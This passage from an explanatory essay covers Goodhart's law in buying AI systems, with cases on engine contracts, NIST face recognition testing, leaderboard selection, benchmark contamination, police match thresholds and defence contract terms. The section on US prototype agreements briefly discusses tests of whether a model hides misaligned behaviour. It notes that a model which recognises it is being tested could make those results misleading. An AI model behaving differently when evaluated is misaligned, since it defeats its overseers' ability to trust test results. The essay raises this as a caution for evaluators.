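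People who disagree about measures are often disagreeing about *d*. A buyer can ask each supplier how it raised its score. Adding more footage of snow suggests that the tasks help each other, while spending weeks tuning the model to one test camera suggests that they compete.

Holmstrom and Milgrom also suggest dividing the work, so that one person does the tasks that are easy to measure and another does the rest. The brigade could pay the detector's supplier partly by results and hire a second company for a fixed fee to build the warning system. That would protect the time spent on warnings, but the two companies would have to cooperate, and the brigade would have no measure of how well they did so.

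### What Goodhart's law means

This problem is often called Goodhart's law, after the British economist Charles Goodhart, who observed in 1975 that a statistical regularity tends to break down once people rely on it to control something. He was writing about monetary policy, in which a government might try to control inflation through a measure of the money supply that had previously risen and fallen with inflation. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern later gave the law its better-known wording: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

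The original version is more exact because it concerns the relationship between two quantities. Suppose that, among detectors built for general use, every 10 extra points on the brigade's test footage has come with 8 extra points in service. The brigade then makes the footage score its main award criterion. A supplier tunes its detector to the camera and roads in the footage, and gains 10 points on the test but only 1 in service. The testers still measure the score correctly, but the brigade can no longer use the old relationship to predict performance in service.

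A score can stop tracking product quality once sales depend on it, even if no supplier cheats. This is only a tendency, so a buyer can't conclude that every measure will immediately become useless. A score tracks quality for longer when the only practical way to raise it is to improve the product.

### Aircraft engines paid for by the hour

The best evidence that such payments can improve a product comes from aircraft engines. Guajardo Andrades (2012), in *Services in Manufacturing Industries*, studied two kinds of maintenance contract that Rolls-Royce offered. Under the traditional kind, customers paid for parts and labour whenever an engine needed work, so a less reliable engine could earn the company more. Under a performance-based contract, customers paid for each hour they flew, and Rolls-Royce paid for repairs.

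The data covered July 2002 to July 2007. The main analysis used 305 engines belonging to 48 customers, and each engine had needed at least one unplanned removal from an aircraft. Engines on performance-based contracts averaged 6,575 flying hours between unplanned removals, and the others averaged 6,016. In an ordinary regression that allowed for differences such as engine age and flight length, the benefit of performance-based contracts was only 30 hours, which was indistinguishable from zero.

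But customers had chosen their contracts. A performance-based contract works partly as insurance, so it attracts customers who expect to use their engines hard. If those engines would have failed more often under either contract, a simple comparison understates the benefit. Guajardo Andrades therefore estimated how likely each engine was to be on a performance-based contract, using the customer's fleet and location and the age of the engine model, and then corrected the reliability estimate for the customer's choice. The estimated benefit rose to about 2,500 flying hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 882 to 4,168. Across several versions of the analysis, reliability was 25% to 40% higher. The journal version, *Impact of Performance-Based Contracting on Product Reliability*, gives the same percentage range.

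Part of the gain seems to have come from more planned maintenance. Engines on performance-based contracts averaged 0.56 planned removals during the study, compared with 0.35 for the others. The gain remained after allowing for this, which suggests that Rolls-Royce also took more care at each visit.

The finding depends heavily on the correction. Everything used to predict the choice of contract could also affect reliability, so the method separates the two effects by assuming a particular statistical distribution for factors missing from the data. A stronger study would have assigned contracts at random, or used a factor that affected the choice of contract but had no separate effect on reliability. The raw figures are also a reason for some caution, because 40% of engines under each kind of contract had at least one unplanned removal.

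Evidence from defence was less clear at the time. Guajardo Andrades cites a 2008 aerospace survey in which 33% of respondents had evidence of better performance or lower cost from such contracts, 36% had none and 31% thought it was too early to tell.

The airlines paid for flying hours, which they wanted, rather than for a laboratory score. When an engine has to be removed for repair, the airline is disrupted immediately, and under a performance-based contract the supplier pays for the repair. An AI detector that misses a lorry may cost its supplier nothing, because nobody may know that the lorry was there. The engine study is therefore better evidence for paying by results in service than for paying by test scores, and it applies to AI only where someone can count the failures.

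### Face recognition under public testing

Suppliers' scores on NIST's face recognition tests have improved greatly. NIST has for many years tested suppliers' software on images that the suppliers do not see, and has published the results with the suppliers' names. In 2018 it reported that the best software failed to find a matching photograph in 0.2% of searches, a twentyfold fall from 4% in 2014. The rate in 2010 was 5%.

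The tests probably helped, because they gave developers a hard target and showed buyers who was ahead. But NIST was already testing between 2010 and 2014, when the failure rate hardly moved. The large improvement came when developers adopted deep neural networks, a form of machine learning that was transforming image recognition in general. Public testing may have spread the better method faster without being the main cause of the gain. Nobody can know how far the failure rate would have fallen without the tests.

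A low overall error rate also didn't show how errors differed between groups of people, which mattered to the public. In 2019 NIST published separate results by group. In tests of whether two photographs showed the same person, some software produced 10 to 100 times as many false matches for some groups as for others. Developers had been competing mainly on overall accuracy, much like the supplier paid only for *t*₁. The results by group gave buyers a second measure to ask about.

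### Leaderboards and leaked answers

A public ranking can also reward suppliers for choosing which results to show. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) examined Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two anonymous answers. The site had let some companies test several versions of a model privately and publish only the score they preferred. Meta tested 27 versions privately before releasing its Llama 4 models.

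Suppose a company tests 27 equally good versions of a product, so their scores differ only by luck. The best score will on average be about two standard errors too high. If the standard error is 10 points, the company gains about 20 points without improving the product. Real versions do differ, so part of the gain may be genuine. A company can separate real improvement from luck by testing its chosen version again on new votes and publishing only the second score.

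The website's operators disputed parts of the analysis, but the release of Llama 4 exposed another weakness. Meta's high-ranking entry was an experimental version tuned for conversation, not the model that the public could download. A procurement team that relied on the ranking would have bought a model that had not been ranked. A buyer can prevent this by measuring the delivered version again, as the brigade does at acceptance.

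Scores can also rise because the answers have leaked. Developers train language models on huge amounts of text from the internet, which may include published test questions. Suppose a model can answer 70% of new questions and has memorised the answers to a fifth of the test. It will score 76% (0.2 × 100 + 0.8 × 70). The developer may not know this has happened.

*A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (Zhang, Da and colleagues, 2024) looked for this effect using about 1,000 new problems written in the style of a popular test. Several model families did worse on the new problems, while the leading models showed little sign of a drop. Contamination is therefore a reason to check a score on new questions, but not enough on its own to dismiss the score.

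The problem is older than AI. Holmstrom and Milgrom mention a teacher in South Carolina who was caught in 1989 giving pupils the answers to a statewide test in order to get a better performance rating. A supplier that deliberately trains on test data is doing the same, but it is harder to catch because it can claim the data was included by accident in text collected from the internet.

### How a police threshold changed the meaning of a match

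Buyers can distort a measure too. British police use facial recognition software to search the Police National Database for unknown suspects. The software compares a suspect's picture with stored custody photographs, scores each for similarity, and returns those above a threshold. The National Physical Laboratory tested this software for the Home Office against about 180,000 images and reported the results in *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025).

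The table shows how often searches found the right person when that person was in the test database, and how often they returned a wrong person when the right one was not in it.

| Threshold | Right person found | Wrong person returned | Wrong person returned, Black women | Wrong person returned, white women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 91.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 0.85 | 97.4% | 0.2% | 1.2% | 0.0% |
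| 0.80 | 99.0% | 2.7% | 9.9% | 0.1% |
| 0.75 | 99.5% | 13.1% | 38.5% | 3.2% |
| 0.70 | 99.8% | 32.6% | 71.6% | 14.9% |

With no threshold, the software ranked the right person first in 3,510 of 3,513 searches. A supplier could truthfully advertise this as 99.9% accuracy. But without a threshold, any search for someone not in the database would return only wrong people.

The threshold also affected how errors were spread across groups. At 0.80, the rate of wrong matches was almost 100 times as high for Black women as for white women. At 0.90 there were no wrong matches, but the software found 98% of Asian people, 91% of white people and 87% of Black people. So a buyer that asks only whether an algorithm is biased will get different answers at different thresholds.

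According to Wilding and Boffey's *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*, police leaders learned of the bias in September 2024. The National Police Chiefs' Council raised the threshold enough to greatly reduce the bias. Forces complained that they were getting fewer investigative leads, and the council reversed the change the following month. Its documents showed that the higher threshold had cut the share of searches returning a possible match from 56% to 14%.

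That fall can overstate the loss, because the share of searches returning a match includes searches that return only wrong people. Suppose police make 1,000 searches and 200 of the suspects are in the database. At the laboratory's rates, a threshold of 0.90 would return the suspect in 184 searches, and no search would return only wrong people. A threshold of 0.70 would return the suspect in 200 searches and only wrong people in 261. The lower threshold would raise the number of searches with a match from 184 to 461, but only 16 of the additional 277 would include the suspect.

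The trade-off in practice may have been more favourable to the police. The laboratory's pictures were mostly good, but a blurred image from a shop camera may give even the right person a low similarity score, so raising the threshold could lose many more correct matches. The Home Office also says trained officers review every result before taking action. If they reject nearly all the wrong faces, a false lead mainly wastes their time, but missing a correct one may leave a serious crime unsolved.

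The full database, however, has more than 19 million photographs, over 100 times as many as the test. More photographs give the software more chances to score a wrong face above the same threshold. Police forces had reported no wrongful arrests from these searches by November 2025, but nobody knows how many people officers had questioned after a false match. A sample of past searches, with the correct answer established for each, would show whether the lower threshold's benefits outweighed its harms, which the percentage of searches returning a match can't show.

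Wilding and Boffey report that the Home Office and the police chiefs refused to disclose the current threshold. Without it, an outsider can't tell which row of the table is closest to the system in use. The Information Commissioner's Office, the data protection regulator, had regular contact with the Home Office and police bodies but had not been told of the bias, according to its *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025).

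The Home Office chose a different algorithm for its new national service through an open competition, with criteria based on performance in its own test environment (Home Office, *Summary*, 2025). It has said that the replacement shows no statistically significant bias. That result, too, applies to particular settings and might not hold if officials change them later. In November 2026 the government announced plans for an oversight body with power to enforce standards (Home Office, *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics*, 2026). Such a body could require police to test again before lowering a threshold.

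To guard against the same problem, a contract should fix the threshold at which the supplier has to meet both error rates, state the size of the database, and name the official who may change the threshold. If the contract paid the supplier for every search that returned a match, the supplier's easiest way to earn more would be to lower the threshold.

### Turning a measure into money

US defence agencies often use prototype agreements, which leave most terms open to negotiation. Pistillo and Stix (2025), in *Assurance of Frontier AI Built for National Security*, explain that a prototype counts as complete when an official decides it has met the "success metrics" in its agreement. These may combine objective and subjective measures. A completed prototype can lead to a production award.

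Meeting the success metrics can therefore be worth much more to a supplier than the prototype fee. Suppose a prototype pays $2 million and could lead to a $60 million order. If a week spent tuning the system to the test raises the supplier's chance of winning the order by five percentage points, it adds $3 million to expected revenue, which is more than the prototype pays. A week spent making the system fail safely might add as much, but only if the metrics include safe failure.

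Pistillo and Stix propose adding maximum failure rates to the agreement for tests of whether a model hides misaligned behaviour and whether the safeguards around it work. The agreement would also specify the access, time, resources and number of tests that evaluators need. If the model exceeded the limits, the agency would not make the production award. Their memorandum draws on Apollo Research's work, and Apollo runs such evaluations and could gain if they were required.

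Specifying the number of tests is the most useful part, because "no failures" means little without it. Even with enough tests, the results could mislead the agency if the supplier trained the model to pass them or the model recognised that it was being tested.

The main US rules for civil agencies are in an April 2025 memorandum from the White House budget office. The memorandum excludes national security systems. Agencies must write contracts that provide for testing and monitoring, reduce dependence on a single supplier, and bar suppliers from training commercial models on non-public government data without permission. Suppliers should also give notice before adding new AI features. A second memorandum, from December 2025, requires contracts for large language models to cover truthfulness and ideological neutrality.

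The terms on notice and monitoring make it easier to keep a score up to date. They don't set a pass mark, so the buyer still has to decide how much worse a new version may be before payment stops. For national security systems, the Pentagon has to put equivalent terms into its own agreements.

Cooke's proposals for CSIS would add similar duties to British defence contracts. The contract would state what prompts a decision on retraining, such as signs of drift, operators' incident reports, a major change in the environment or a new defence policy. It would also name who must decide, which for routine retraining would be the organisation's Responsible AI Senior Officer.

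For the brigade, one trigger could be fewer than 160 vehicles flagged in a monthly sample of 200. If the detector's true hit rate stayed at 86%, the trigger would go off falsely in fewer than one month in 100. If the rate fell to 76%, it would go off in about nine months in ten. Without an agreed number, the brigade and the supplier might argue for months about whether a bad result was bad luck.

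Cooke also wants monitoring, retraining and updates to have a protected budget from the start. If the brigade pays for each retraining, the supplier earns more from a model that drifts quickly. A fixed annual fee gives the supplier a reason to build a model that lasts, but the supplier would also save money by failing to notice drift, so the brigade should choose and check the monthly sample itself.

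The faster approval route that Cooke proposes for routine updates also gives suppliers an incentive to describe a major redesign as a routine update to avoid the full process. Under the proposal, the Defence AI Centre would publish the criteria for the faster route, and the programme's technical and assurance authority would approve its use. This would take the decision away from the supplier, but the authority would need enough information about the update to judge it.

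### Remedies and their cost to small suppliers

A buyer can reduce gaming in several ways, but each one costs suppliers money, usually a larger share of revenue for a small company. Defence buyers want small companies to compete because much AI expertise is outside the large contractors. CSIS reports that the Ministry of Defence's ten largest suppliers receive 39% of its procurement budget.

| Remedy | What it prevents | What it leaves open | Main cost to a small supplier |
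|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden tests, regularly refreshed | Memorising answers | Neglect of anything outside the test | Cannot study its failures in detail |
| Minimum thresholds | Trading away a measured safety property for a higher total | Neglect of unmeasured properties | More tests to prepare for and pass |
| Payment on field results | Good test scores that don't carry over to service | Failures that nobody notices | Waits for money and may lose it by chance |
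| Rights to data and retesting | Unannounced changes and dependence on the supplier's own figures | A poor choice of test | May expose its most valuable property |

Hidden tests are the cheapest of these for suppliers if the buyer runs them. Their main drawback is that a company learns little from a single score. A large company can make up for this by collecting its own data in many countries, but a small one may not be able to. The buyer can help by publishing a practice set with the same mix of conditions and releasing old test sets when it replaces them. It should also limit the number of entries from each supplier. Otherwise a company that can afford to submit 27 versions has 27 chances to score well by luck, and it learns a little more about the hidden test from the feedback on each entry.

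If testers can measure safe failure, the brigade can set a minimum for it, which changes the result of the earlier model. Suppose the minimum takes 50 days of work to reach and the £2,000 bonus for accuracy remains. The supplier still works 120 days, but now spends 50 on safe failure and 70 on accuracy. The value to the brigade is 50 × 70, or 3,500, compared with 2,500 under the fixed fee. The bonus now improves the detector instead of making it worthless, because the supplier can no longer take the time from safe failure. However, the supplier has no reason to exceed the minimum, so the brigade has to set it at the level it needs.

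The expense comes from the additional tests. If a supplier has to pay £25,000 for each of four tests, the £100,000 total is 10% of a £1 million contract but only 0.5% of a £20 million one. The buyer can pay for the tests itself or, if the supplier has not changed the model, accept results from an earlier competition. Platforms such as the AI Model Arena could supply some of those results.

Payment on field results is the strongest protection against a product that does well only in tests, because it rewards performance the buyer can see in use. It is also the hardest for a small company to finance. If the brigade holds back 30% of a £2 million contract until a trial nine months later, a company that borrows the missing £600,000 at 12% a year pays £54,000 in interest. A company that can borrow at 6% pays £27,000.

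Chance adds a larger risk. Suppose the supplier gets the £600,000 only if the detector flags at least 166 of 200 vehicles, or 83%. A detector with a true hit rate of 86% would fail about one time in ten. A large company with ten such contracts can expect to lose one payment and survive, but a small company might not survive losing the payment on its only contract. The buyer can reduce this risk by using a larger sample or paying in proportion to the result. The buyer and supplier also have to agree which conditions count, so that the supplier doesn't lose money because the brigade flew its drones in weather that the contract excluded.

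A ministry's rights to data and models can threaten a small company's whole business if the trained model is its main asset. Cooke wants standard clauses that cover training data, model weights (the numbers a model learns in training), test data and configuration files, and that base the ministry's rights on what the mission needs. The brief acknowledges that existing arrangements can disadvantage small companies that depend on keeping their intellectual property.

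Cooke proposes requiring escrow only in contracts above a certain threshold. A neutral third party would hold the files and release them only if the supplier fails or refuses access. Suppliers would also have to provide the tools and documents needed to move the system to another company. That protects the buyer if the supplier goes bankrupt, but preparing the documents takes engineers' time that a small company may not have budgeted for.

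A right to retest is less intrusive than ownership. The brigade can compare an update with the old version without having the training data or the right to give the model to a competitor. It would need the training data to check for contamination or to retrain the detector after the supplier had left the market.

For a low-risk tool from a small supplier, a right to retest and a hidden test paid for by the buyer would probably be enough. The brigade's detector justifies further safeguards because lives may depend on its warnings. The buyer could also set a minimum requirement for safe failure and hold back a modest part of the price until the winter trial. It could pay the rest on delivery so that the supplier can afford to wait.
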